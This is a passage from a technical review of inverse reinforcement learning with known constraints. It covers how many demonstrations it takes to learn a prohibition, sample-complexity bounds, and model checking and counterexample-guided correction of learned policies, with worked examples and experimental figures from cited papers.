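| Regularization or early stopping | Yes | Yes, through the tolerance ε | Yes |
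| Averages hide individual trajectories | Yes | Yes | Yes, for rules that span several steps |

### Would a richer reward model be enough?

Some of these problems come from using too few features, and modern IRL often represents the reward with a neural network instead. A sufficiently flexible reward might learn to penalize forbidden states heavily enough to make explicit constraints unnecessary. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* accepts that a learner can acquire safety implicitly, through a reward that penalizes unsafe behaviour.

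*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) provides the best evidence for the argument. It proves that ordinary IRL and a more complicated method designed for learning constraints solve the same problem if the learned costs can grow without limit. It also tests both methods on five simulated robots, mostly with limits on where the robot could go. Even a basic version of IRL had a lower violation rate than the specialized method, and the difference was statistically significant on three of four summary measures. The comparison shows that learning a penalty can work about as well as learning a constraint, but not that IRL is better in general, because the results varied a lot between training runs and the two methods used different reinforcement-learning algorithms.

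Hugessen and colleagues gave the algorithm the task reward and had it learn only the costs, which is an easier problem than standard IRL. In the three-route example, the learner would be given w = 0.693, so it would not attribute the absence of A to a preference for long routes.

Their equivalence result also depends on costs that can grow without limit, but costs tend to be restricted in both theory and practice. Hugessen and colleagues note that a guarantee for a related method requires a bounded class of costs. In their experiments, they first clipped the costs to a fixed range, then tried an L2 penalty only on states the expert had visited, so the cost of other states could keep growing. With the L2 penalty, the agent earned more reward before its first violation, and its violation rate was slightly but not significantly higher. In the three-route example, this is like penalizing the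 costs of B and C but not v. Doing so avoids the 4.3% floor, but training still takes about 1/P(A) steps to reach a given P(A).

A finite penalty can be enough if the policy always takes the route with the highest reward instead of choosing at random. But as in the earlier example of the two paths, this holds only until conditions change. With v = −4.27 and w = 0.693, the penalty is equivalent to 4.27 / 0.693 ≈ 6.2 kilometres of driving, so the policy avoids A until roadworks make every permitted route longer than about 8.2 kilometres.

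Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found this kind of failure in a reward that maximum entropy IRL had learned. A simulated robot had to reach a recharging tile without touching lava, and the features included a marker for lava. In the original grid, the best policy under the learned reward avoided the lava and recharged. When the researchers removed one recharging tile, the best policy went through the lava, although a safe path to another tile existed. The discount factor was 0.69, so a reward ten steps away was worth only about 2% of an immediate one. With discounting this steep, a long detour can lose more reward than the finite penalty for touching lava.

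Yue and colleagues tested the same weakness on four small grids with forbidden cells. They learned penalties in grids where the reward for reaching the goal was 1, then reused them where the reward was 2, 7, 7 and 15 and random moves were twice as common. In the original grids, the penalties worked and training converged faster than with explicit constraints. In the new grids, the resulting policies entered forbidden cells, while policies that used learned constraints reduced their violations to around zero. Hugessen and colleagues offer a partial answer, arguing that one can impose the cost function learned by IRL as a constraint in the new task and recalculate its weight, instead of reusing it as a fixed penalty.

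A richer reward model makes sense when nobody knows the rule beforehand, but it is a roundabout way to enforce a rule the designer already knows. To add a marker for a forbidden route, the designer must already have a test that recognizes that route. The ideal weight for the marker is minus infinity, which has the same effect as using the test to exclude the route. Excluding it directly requires no training steps, no regularization and no guess about why the expert avoided it.

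## How many demonstrations it takes to learn a prohibition

Ding and Xue also criticized standard IRL for the number of demonstrations it needs. The number needed to learn a prohibition depends mainly on how often the expert would do the forbidden thing if it were allowed.

### Evidence from a clean record

Suppose an expert who was free to use the pedestrian street would do so with probability q on each drive, independently of the other drives. The chance of n drives without it is then (1 − q)^n. If the street is forbidden and the expert always obeys, the chance is 1. A clean record is therefore 1/(1 − q)^n times as probable with the ban as without it. This ratio reaches 20 to 1 when

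n ≥ ln 20 / (−ln(1 − q)) ≈ 3/q

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3 and −ln(1 − q) is close to q when q is small.

| Probability q that a free expert would do it | Clean demonstrations for 20-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

At one drive each morning, the last row would take 82 years.

*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) expresses the same ratio in terms of partition functions. In the maximum entropy model, adding a constraint that every demonstration satisfies leaves the demonstrations' rewards unchanged but shrinks the partition function from Z to Z_C, so each demonstration becomes Z/Z_C times as probable. Z_C/Z is the share of probability that the constraint leaves in place, or 1 − q, so this ratio is again 1/(1 − q). The most likely single constraint is therefore the one with the highest q among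 those that no demonstration breaks.

The probability of a ban depends on how common bans are as well as on the evidence. If one street in 100 is closed to cars, the odds of a ban start at 1 to 99, and evidence of 20 to 1 raises them to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17% rather than 95%. A learner that considers many streets at once also needs more evidence about each. Among 1,000 permitted streets with q = 0.01, about 50 will be missing from 299 drives by chance. Reducing that expected number to 0.05 takes 986 drives, or roughly 10/q.

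The calculation also assumes that the learner knows q, which depends on the reward. In the three-route example, an expert with w = 0.693 would take route A on 76% of drives if it were allowed, so three drives without A are enough. But a designer using IRL has to estimate w from the same drives, and a preference for long routes would partly explain why A is absent. If the designer refits w with and without the ban, each drive is only about 1.8 times as probable with the ban, instead of 4.2 times, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about six drives. If the reward also includes a feature that marks A, with no limit on its weight, the factor falls to 1, because a large enough penalty explains the drives as well as a ban does, and more drives would not help distinguish the two.

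q depends on the circumstances, so a designer who can choose when to record should choose times when breaking the rule would be tempting. If drivers would use the pedestrian street on 1% of normal mornings but on half of mornings when the main road is closed, five recordings from closure days provide as much evidence as 299 from normal days.

### From clean runs to a violation rate

The same arithmetic limits what we can infer from a clean record about how often the expert, or a learned policy, breaks the rule. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)^n. This falls below 5% once p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. So 100 clean runs show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%, and 1,000 show that it is below about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that a car leaves the road on at most one drive in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean drives.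 If one of the n runs breaks the rule, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n.

These figures assume independent runs under the conditions in which the policy will operate, so a thousand drives without a violation on dry roads give no upper bound on the violation rate on ice.

The limit applies to demonstrations as well as tests. A hundred demonstrations with no violations are compatible with an expert who breaks the rule nearly 3% of the time, so no algorithm can infer a much lower rate from them without further assumptions. A designer who knows the rule can supply such an assumption directly.

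### A general bound, and why it does not limit violations

Theorists usually bound lost reward instead of violations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound that covers IRL both with and without constraints. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the expert by at most ε if the number of demonstrations is

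N = (32R² / ε²) × ln(2d / δ)

rounded up, where:

- d is the number of features.
- R is the largest absolute value that any feature takes in any state and action.
- ε is the permitted shortfall in average reward per step, with later steps discounted. In maximum causal entropy IRL, this average includes a bonus for randomness.
- δ is the permitted chance that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee fail.

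The theorem assumes that the expert is optimal for some weighted sum of the features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

With R = 1, 20 features and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 21,391 demonstrations for ε = 0.1 and a hundred times as many, about 2.1 million, for ε = 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, each demonstration must also be at least 437 steps long in the first case and 666 in the second. The number of demonstrations grows slowly with the number of features because d is inside the logarithm, so using 2,000 features instead of 20 raises the first figure only to 36,128. By this measure, it is practical to add a marker for every known prohibition.

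The numbers come from estimating the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. Here it puts all d averages within ε/4 of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. Cutting the trajectories short adds at most another ε/4 of error to each average. Since the weights add up to at most 1, the estimate of the expert's reward is off by at most ε/2. This error can count twice, for a total of ε, because the learner may find a policy that fits the recorded averages better than the expert's own behaviour does.

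Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound for rare events because it doesn't account for how little a rate near zero varies from sample to sample. Used on its own, it would require 14,979 clean runs to show that a violation rate is below 1%, while the exact calculation requires 299.

A bigger problem is that a policy can have a small shortfall in average reward and still violate the prohibition often. Suppose the true reward penalizes a forbidden state by 0.5, the discount factor is 0.99, and the learned policy enters that state for one step on every drive. One step makes up at most 1% of the discounted average, so the violation lowers that average by at most 0.005. The policy therefore satisfies the guarantee for ε = 0.01 even though it breaks the rule on every drive. For the guarantee to force the violation rate below 1%, ε would have to be below 0.00005, which takes about 86 billion demonstrations.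 If the expert avoids the state only because of the rule, the true reward may contain no penalty, and breaking the rule may even increase the average.

For maximum causal entropy IRL, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound the difference between the learned policy's action probabilities and the expert's. The difference, summed over actions and averaged over the states the expert visits, is at most √(2ε/β), where β is the weight of the randomness bonus. With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.14, which still allows the learned policy to choose a forbidden action 7% of the time at each step. The bound does not cover states the expert never visits.

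### Lower bounds and what they count

A lower bound gives the number of observations that any algorithm needs in the worst case. The best-known lower bounds for IRL mostly count observations of how the environment behaves rather than demonstrations.

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the learner needs at least on the order of n log n samples for a problem with n states. The learner knows the expert's policy and has to find a reward that makes that policy optimal, but must estimate the transition probabilities from observed trajectories. The proof constructs many two-action problems with slightly different transition probabilities, each with a reward that works for that problem and none of the others. The learner therefore has to work out which problem it faces, and each observation provides only a little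 information about this.

Two years earlier, *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) had shown that on the order of n² log(nk)/β² samples are enough. Here k is the number of actions, and β is the margin by which the expert's action must beat every other action, not the weight of the randomness bonus as before. For 81 states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the paper's full formula requires at least 270 trillion samples. If the expert's action can at best tie with another, the margin is zero and no finite number of samples is enough, because even the slightest error in the estimated transitions can make the other action appear better.

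Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner query any state, action and time step and observe what happens next. The learner has to estimate the whole set of rewards that would make the expert optimal, to within ε. When the transition probabilities stay the same throughout a task of H steps, with S states and A actions, the expected number of queries in the worst case is at least

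(H²SA / 512ε²) × (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5)

For 81 states, three actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, this is about 340,000 queries. A designer with an accurate road map already knows where each turn leads, so they need none of these queries. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) also bounds the number of samples needed from the environment, but for inferring unknown constraints.

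An appendix to the paper by Metelli and colleagues comes much closer to the question of prohibitions. This time the learner knows the transitions but not the expert's policy, and has to find out which actions the expert ever takes. The authors assume that the expert takes each of these actions with at least some minimum probability π_min. For an expert whose policy does not change over time, the expected number of queries in the worst case is at least

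S × ln(1/δ) / (4 ln(1/(1 − π_min)))

This is the formula behind the 3/q rule, with π_min in place of q, δ in place of 1/20, and an extra factor of S/4. The reasoning is also the same. The proof compares an expert who never takes a certain action with one who takes it with probability π_min in a single state, and each visit to that state without the action favours the first expert by a factor of 1/(1 − π_min). With 81 states, π_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 6,000 queries. The bound grows without limit as π_min approaches zero, and the paper calls the problem "non-learnable".

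Ordinary demonstrations are less efficient than these queries, because the designer cannot send the expert straight to the state in question. If one drive in ten passes the entrance to the pedestrian street, and a free expert would turn into it on 10% of those drives, q is 0.01 per drive. The designer then needs 299 drives instead of 29 observations at the entrance.

### Slow learning and no learning

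All these counts are useful only if more demonstrations help. In the three-route example, maximum entropy IRL never learns the prohibition if length is the only feature. If a feature also marks the forbidden route and there is no regularization, it can learn the prohibition, but only slowly, because n drives without a violation support an upper limit of about 3/n on the probability of one.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the case of unlimited data on a grid of 36 cells, where a simulated expert could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted areas. They gave the learner the expert's exact visiting frequencies, as if it had seen infinitely many demonstrations. IRL with the constraints reproduced these frequencies with a total difference below 0.00001. Without the constraints, the difference was 0.095 when the reward had features only for the 20 cells on the edge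 of the grid, and 0.009 when every cell had its own feature. In principle, a reward with a feature for every cell can reproduce the effect of these limits through penalties, so the remaining 0.009 may come from imperfect training.

A learner with adequate features can still fail if the demonstrations contain no information about the rule. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures this information by how much the optimal policy changes when part of the reward changes. If the policy does not change, no number of trajectories can reveal that part of the reward. For example, if bollards blocked the pedestrian street throughout the recordings, the driver's attitude to driving there would remain unknown. If the policy changes only slightly, the learner needs many trajectories.

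In the maximum entropy model with deterministic transitions, the information one drive provides about the marker's weight v is P(A) × (1 − P(A)), where P(A) is the probability of taking the forbidden route. At P(A) = 0.24 this is 0.18, but at P(A) = 0.0001 it is about 0.0001, so estimating v equally precisely takes about 1,800 times as many drives. The penalty that would reproduce the expert's behaviour is therefore harder to estimate when that behaviour is closer to a strict prohibition.

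Villin and colleagues use this measure to decide where to collect demonstrations. Their learner can change the environment, for instance the road conditions in a driving simulator. It first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the environment that should give the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. If the first phase is long enough, the worst-case shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/n over n rounds. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes about ten times as many demonstrations, compared with a hundred times as many under the formula with ε². In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors to learn an equally transferable reward.

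Choosing environments in this way should also help with learning prohibitions, since it could create situations where the demonstrator would gain by breaking a rule, which makes it informative when they don't. However, the method does not use known constraints, and its guarantee assumes reward weights of limited size, so the guarantee covers a hard constraint only when it is approximated by a finite penalty.

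A designer can often tell whether a method is learning a prohibition slowly or not at all by training it on more and more demonstrations and measuring the violation rate each time. If the rate keeps falling, more data will help. If the rate levels off well above zero, as it seems to have done for the competing methods in Ding and Xue's experiment, the designer should suspect the features, the regularization or the range of situations recorded.

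### What stating the constraints saves

None of the theorems above proves that stating the rules reduces the number of demonstrations needed, though it seems obvious that it should. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula gives the same N with or without constraints. The nearest result from ordinary reinforcement learning is in *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020), which studies learners that have to discover how an environment works while respecting budget constraints. Its sample bounds are higher than the best known bounds without constraints, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints. This increase is modest, given that the learner has to satisfy the constraints as well as earn reward. But the result concerns samples of the environment, so we can infer little from it about demonstrations in IRL.

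The constraints affect whether the formula for N applies, because it requires a reward within the permitted range under which the expert is optimal. With the constraints in place, the expert only has to be better than other policies that obey them. Otherwise the reward must also make the expert better than policies that break the rules, which can require a large penalty. In a choice between two otherwise equal actions, maximum entropy IRL needs a penalty of about 14 to reduce the probability of the forbidden one to one in a million. Letting the weights add up to 14 instead of 1 has the same effect on the formula as multiplying R by 14, so N grows 196-fold, from 21,391 to about 4.2 million. This suggests that stating the constraint greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but it compares two upper bounds, and a learner without the constraint may need far fewer demonstrations than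 the proof requires.

The same demonstrations can be used to learn both the reward and the prohibition, so the total needed is roughly the larger of the numbers needed for each. In the three-route example, about six drives are enough to detect the ban, but even after 100 drives the estimate of w has a margin of error of about ±0.25. Stating the ban therefore saves hardly any drives, although it still corrects the reward estimate. If 100 demonstrations are enough to learn the reward and q is 0.0001, stating the prohibition reduces the total from about 30,000 to 100.

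Knowing a rule in advance thus saves the most demonstrations when the expert would rarely want to break it. A learner with the right reward but without the rule would break it on only about one drive in 10,000. That rate may be acceptable for parking on a verge but not for hitting a pedestrian, and it can rise if conditions change.

The most striking measured savings come from Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*. Signal temporal logic is a version of temporal logic for continuous measurements such as distance and speed. It gives each trajectory a score for how well it satisfies a formula, in addition to a yes or no. The method works as follows:

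1. The designer writes the task as a set of formulas, such as "eventually, the gripper is within a small distance of the target".
2. The algorithm scores each demonstration on every formula, combines the scores and ranks the demonstrations.
3. It fits a reward function that favours the states in highly ranked demonstrations.
4. It trains a policy on this reward, and the policy's own best trajectories can replace or join the demonstrations for the next round.

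The researchers tested it on four simulated robot-arm tasks, with five demonstrations each.

| Task | Puranic and colleagues | Earlier IRL methods | Behaviour cloning and other imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Reaching a surgical needle | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Placing a cube | 5 | 16 | 20 |
| Opening a door | 5 | 16 | 100 |

The learned policies succeeded in over 99% of trials on the two reaching tasks, in 96% on the cube task, and in 100% on the door task. One of the five cube demonstrations and two of the five door demonstrations were failures. The IRL methods used between 3 and 20 times as many demonstrations.

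The formulas mostly state the goal, such as moving the cube to its target or turning the door's hinge far enough, and the only limit among them is on time, so this saving should not be credited to known prohibitions. A learner that receives the goal has much less to infer from demonstrations than one that receives only a list of forbidden states. The results also measure only task success, so they do not show whether the policies would have obeyed a safety rule.

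The comparison with other methods is also loose. The competitors' numbers come from other papers, which used different algorithms and training conditions. One competitor used between 4 and 16 demonstrations on the cube and door tasks, and the table lists it as using 16. With 4, its training on the door task was much less stable. Puranic and colleagues also trained for a long time in simulation, from 200,000 steps for the simplest task to 10 million for the cube. Demonstrations may be scarcer than simulator time, but a designer without a good simulator could not use long training to get by with fewer demonstrations.

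To isolate how much it helps to know a prohibition in advance, an experiment would have to run the same algorithm on the same demonstrations with and without the rule, and repeat this for rules with different values of q. If the estimate above is right, stating the rule should save few demonstrations when q is high and thousands when q is low, provided that the reward model can express the rule. If the reward model can't express it, the learner without the rule should never do as well as the learner with it, however many demonstrations it gets.

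## Checking a learned policy for violations and correcting it

A designer who knows the rules can also leave them out of learning and check the learned policy against them afterwards. The designer runs standard IRL, computes how often the policy breaks the rules and, if that is too often, changes the reward and tries again. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) turned this procedure into an algorithm. Its motivating example is a policy far more dangerous than the expert it imitated.

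### A policy more dangerous than its expert

An agent starts in the upper-left corner of an eight-by-eight grid and heads for the lower-right corner. At each step it can stay put or move to an adjacent cell, but 20% of the time it moves at random instead. Some cells are unsafe, and the constraint limits the probability of entering any of them within 64 steps. The expert follows the best policy for the true reward, but because of the random moves it enters an unsafe cell in 24.6% of runs.

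Zhou and Li ran apprenticeship learning on 10,000 demonstrations by this expert, none of which entered an unsafe cell. The learned policy entered one with probability 82.6%. The learned reward was high near the goal but almost the same in the unsafe cells as in the cells around them, so it did not steer the policy away from the unsafe cells.

The reward had only four features, each highest at one cell and falling off with the squared distance from it. No feature marks the unsafe cells, so an unsafe cell has similar feature values to its safe neighbours. Zhou and Li also blame the demonstrations, because people usually show how a task succeeds and not how it fails.

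These explanations are incomplete. The features are coarse, but Zhou and Li's algorithm later used them to find a policy that entered an unsafe cell only 4.2% of the time. Adding failed runs to the demonstrations would not have helped apprenticeship learning, because it is designed to match every demonstration it receives. The tolerance ε may be part of the problem. Zhou and Li used ε = 10 in their experiments, with four features between 0 and 1. If two policies behave differently for only five steps per run, their feature expectations cannot differ by more than 10, so apprenticeship learning could accept a policy that briefly passes through unsafe cells as a close enough match.

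The demonstrations were also a selected sample. An expert that fails on 24.6% of runs has about a 1 in 10^1226 chance of producing 10,000 clean runs in a row, so the 10,000 must exclude the failures. The 82.6% figure therefore describes learning from successes only, which is realistic, since people often delete failed recordings. But Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee does not apply here, because it assumes a fair sample of the expert's behaviour. All 10,000 demonstrations would also pass a check for forbidden states, so checking the demonstrations can't replace checking the policy.

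### Computing the probability of a violation

The number of states in which a policy agrees with the expert is a poor guide to its safety. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives the example of a policy for crossing a frozen lake that matches the expert everywhere except in one state, where it steps towards a hole. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, reports a more extreme case. A simulated taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. One policy chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states and met this requirement with probability zero. An earlier version chose an optimal action in 37.9% of states and met it with probability one, because its mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome.

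Model checking computes the probability of a violation from a model of the task. Suppose a learned policy drives to the station along an icy road with two junctions, right beside the pedestrian street. At the first junction, the car gets through to the second with probability 0.9 and slides into the pedestrian street with probability 0.1. At the second, it reaches the station with probability 0.8, slides into the pedestrian street with probability 0.1, and has to return to the first junction with probability 0.1. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of ever entering the pedestrian street from each junction, then

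p₁ = 0.1 + 0.9 × p₂

p₂ = 0.1 + 0.1 × p₁

The solution is p₁ ≈ 0.209, so the policy breaks a 20% limit. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule. The probability of a violation is 1 for an unsafe state, and for any other state it is the average of the next states' probabilities, weighted by how likely each next state is. If the limit covers a fixed number of steps, the software starts with zero for every safe state and applies this rule that many times. In the example, the probability of a violation is 10% within one step, 19% within two, 19.9% within three and 20.7% within four.

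Zhou and Li used a program called PRISM for this calculation. They wrote the limits in probabilistic computation tree logic, a temporal logic that can express requirements such as "the probability of entering an unsafe state within 64 steps is at most 20%". To check a rule about order, the designer can run the same calculation on the product of the task and the memory.

Zhou and Li consider only policies that always choose the same action in the same state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends the check to policies that choose actions at random, as those from maximum entropy IRL do.

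A hard constraint corresponds to a limit of zero, so the check depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. On the icy road, any chance of sliding would break the rule.

When a policy exceeds its limit, a second program extracts a counterexample, which is a set of violating trajectories whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. On the icy road, the most probable violations are:

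- sliding at the first junction (10%)
- sliding at the second (9%)
- returning once and then sliding at the first (0.9%)
- returning once and then sliding at the second (0.81%)

The first two are enough for a counterexample when the limit is 15%, but a limit of 20% requires all four. Zhou and Li note that high limits can slow the extraction, and they suggest a lower limit for this step, which keeps only the most probable violations.

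### Moving the reward away from counterexamples

Zhou and Li's algorithm, counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning, works as follows:

1. Start a collection of safe policies with one that meets the limit, even if it is useless. Run ordinary apprenticeship learning to get the first candidate.
2. Check the candidate. If it meets the limit and its feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, return it.
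3. If it meets the limit but is not close enough to the expert, add it to the safe collection. If it exceeds the limit, extract a counterexample and compute the average features of its trajectories.
4. Choose new reward weights, compute the optimal policy for them, and return to step 2 with that policy as the candidate.

In step 4, the algorithm chooses the weights w, with length at most 1, that maximize the smallest value of

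w · [k × (μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − k) × (μ_π′ − μ_cex)]

Here μ_E is the average of the features in the demonstrations, μ_π and μ_π′ are the feature expectations of any two policies in the safe collection (which may be the same), and μ_cex is the feature average for any counterexample. The first part favours the expert over the safe policies, and the second favours the safe policies over the counterexamples. k, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. With k = 1, the formula is ordinary apprenticeship learning.

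Suppose the two features are nearness to the goal and nearness to danger. The demonstrations average (0.9, 0.1), the only safe policy stays at the start with (0, 0), and the only counterexample has (0.8, 0.7). The weights are then proportional to these values:

| k | Weight on nearness to the goal | Weight on nearness to danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.475 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.3 |
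| 0 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

At k = 1, the reward slightly favours danger, because the expert passed closer to it than a policy that never moved. At k = 0.75, the reward favours the goal and penalizes danger. At k = 0, it penalizes both, because the trajectories in the counterexample also came near the goal. The best policy is then to stay at the start.

The algorithm therefore tries to keep k high. It starts with k at 1 and, in the experiments, moved k halfway towards a lower bound after each unsafe candidate. After a safe candidate, it makes the current k the new lower bound and resets k to 1. If k comes very close to the lower bound and the candidate is still unsafe, the algorithm returns the safe policy whose features are closest to the expert's.

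Zhou and Li prove that the returned policy always meets the limit and is at least as close to the expert, in feature expectations, as the starting policy. The safety guarantee is strong but requires a safe starting policy. On the grid, staying in the first cell is safe enough. For other tasks, software can compute the policy with the lowest possible violation probability. The performance guarantee is weak because the algorithm may return the useless starting policy even when a better safe policy exists.

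Another way to use a counterexample is to ask the expert about it. In *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (2019), a verifier finds a trajectory that breaks the requirement, the expert gives acceptable actions for a state where the policy needs correcting, and the learner looks for a policy compatible with all the answers so far. The learner finds out what to do as well as what to avoid, but the expert has to remain available during learning.

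### What the corrections cost

On the grid, Zhou and Li's algorithm found a policy with a violation probability of 19.0% when the limit was 20%, and one with 4.2% when the limit was 5%. Both were safer than the expert, whose violation probability was 24.6%. These figures don't measure how well the policies reached the goal.

The cart-pole experiment also measures performance. A cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The rule forbids the pole from leaning more than 20 degrees to one side while the cart is more than 0.3 units from the centre on that side. Zhou and Li used 2,000 demonstrations, each lasting the full 200 steps without a violation.

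| Policy | Computed violation probability | Average steps upright |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning | 49.1% | 165 |
| Corrected, 30% limit | 17.2% | 121 |
| Corrected, 25% limit | 9.3% | 136 |
| Corrected, 20% limit | 17.2% | 122 |
| Corrected, 15% limit | 6.9% | 118 |
| Corrected, 10% limit | 7.2% | 136 |
| Corrected, 5% limit | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall immediately, before the cart can leave the centre. A simple way to trade safety against performance would be to choose randomly, before each run, between this policy and the one from apprenticeship learning. Using the apprenticeship learning policy on 15% of runs would lower the violation probability to 7.2%, and runs would average 31 steps. The corrected policy with the same violation probability averages 136 steps, so the algorithm does much more than make the agent passive.

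The method does not find the best available policy. The policy it found under the 10% limit also satisfies the 30% limit, and is both safer and longer-lasting than the one it found under the 30% limit. Zhou and Li attribute the drop to 83 steps under the 5% limit to the agent having less room to manoeuvre. But the demonstrations lasted 200 steps without a violation. Unless they too were a selected sample, the rule allows much better performance, and the drop probably comes from the learner's features or its approximate model of the task.

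The results for mountain-car, the third task, support the same conclusion. A car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to reach the right-hand summit within 66 steps, and it must drive slowly near both edges. The 2,000 demonstrations averaged 40 steps and contained no violations. The policy learned by apprenticeship learning took 54 steps on average and broke the speed rule with probability 69.2%. With the violation probability limited to 30%, the corrected policy took 64 steps and broke the rule with probability 18.9%. With a 20% limit, that probability fell to 4.9%, but the car never reached the summit in time.

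### When the model is wrong

A guarantee from model checking applies only to the model being checked. Zhou and Li did not know the exact dynamics of cart-pole or mountain-car, so they estimated a model of each from sampled data and used these models to compute the violation probabilities. The step counts come from 5,000 runs in the actual simulator. If the cart-pole model is accurate, the policy with a computed probability of 0.04% should have broken the rule about twice in those runs. Counting the violations would have tested the model directly, but Zhou and Li report only the computed probabilities.

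*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that small errors in a model can add up along a trajectory. If the real chance of sliding at each icy junction is 15% instead of 10%, and the chance of reaching the station is correspondingly lower, the probability of entering the pedestrian street is 30% instead of 21%.

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) describes a standard way to allow for this by putting a confidence interval around each estimated probability. Suppose the designer saw 10 slides in 100 passes through each junction. A 95% interval for the chance of sliding then runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. The check has to allow for the upper end, where the probability of entering the pedestrian street would be 35%. With 10,000 passes through each junction and the same share of slides, that probability would be only 22%.

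*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) narrows the uncertainty by using known connections between the probabilities. If the same ice causes the slides at both junctions, the designer can pool the observations, which lowers the 35% to about 30%.

More data will not help if the model leaves out something important. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a treatment policy on a model with 717 states, estimated from about 17,000 patient records. The policy achieved the highest survival probability possible in the model, 87.5%. But in 93.4% of states, the most important input to its decisions was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, not the patient's condition. Gross warns that the policy may not generalize beyond the model, which groups patients into a few hundred clusters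 and reflects treatment between 2001 and 2012.

### Testing without a model

If the designer has a simulator but no table of transition probabilities, the simplest test is to run the policy many times and count the violations. If n runs produce no violations, the earlier bound of about 3/n applies, but a policy whose violation rate is close to the limit takes many more runs to test. For example, if the true rate is 4.2% and the limit is 5%, a test of roughly 2,000 runs has only about a 50% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the policy meets the limit.

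Statistical model checking is one way to check a learned policy for violations. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version for neural networks, which its developers tried on a simplified racing task. This version needs a model of the task that a computer can run, but no access to the network's inner workings.

Random runs are an inefficient way to find rare violations. Falsification searches for them deliberately, for example by varying the starting state or the behaviour of other cars. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that falsification finds faults effectively, but that finding none does not guarantee that none exist.

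A designer can also build a model from the policy's own runs. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, group the states an agent has visited into boxes, estimate the transitions between boxes, and extract counterexamples from this model. The agent then practises on small simulations built from those counterexamples before returning to the real task. In their experiments, this reduced violations during exploration by an average of 40.3% compared with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Their agent is given the reward and discovers unsafe states only by entering them. A designer with a list of prohibitions could label the unsafe boxes in advance, but would still have to learn the reward.

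### Larger tasks

Zhou and Li's check took 1.4 seconds on the 64-cell grid and 23 seconds on one with 4,096 cells, and the algorithm repeats it for every candidate. A detailed model of a car in traffic would have far too many states for this method. A tool can keep the model smaller by building only the part that the policy can reach. Gross's tool does this, but the largest taxi model still had only 16,496 states.

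Katz and colleagues extended model checking to neural networks with continuous inputs. They divided the inputs into cells and used a verification tool to find every action the network could choose within each cell. They assumed the worst of those actions and the worst possible next cell, so the computed probability of a violation can be too high but never too low. The cells need to be small only near the boundaries between actions. Using larger cells elsewhere cut the time for the first stage from an estimated 16,000 seconds to 656 for networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. These networks had only four continuous inputs, and Katz and colleagues say the method would not scale well to images. Their guarantee also depends on assumptions about how pilots behave, including that they accelerate in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

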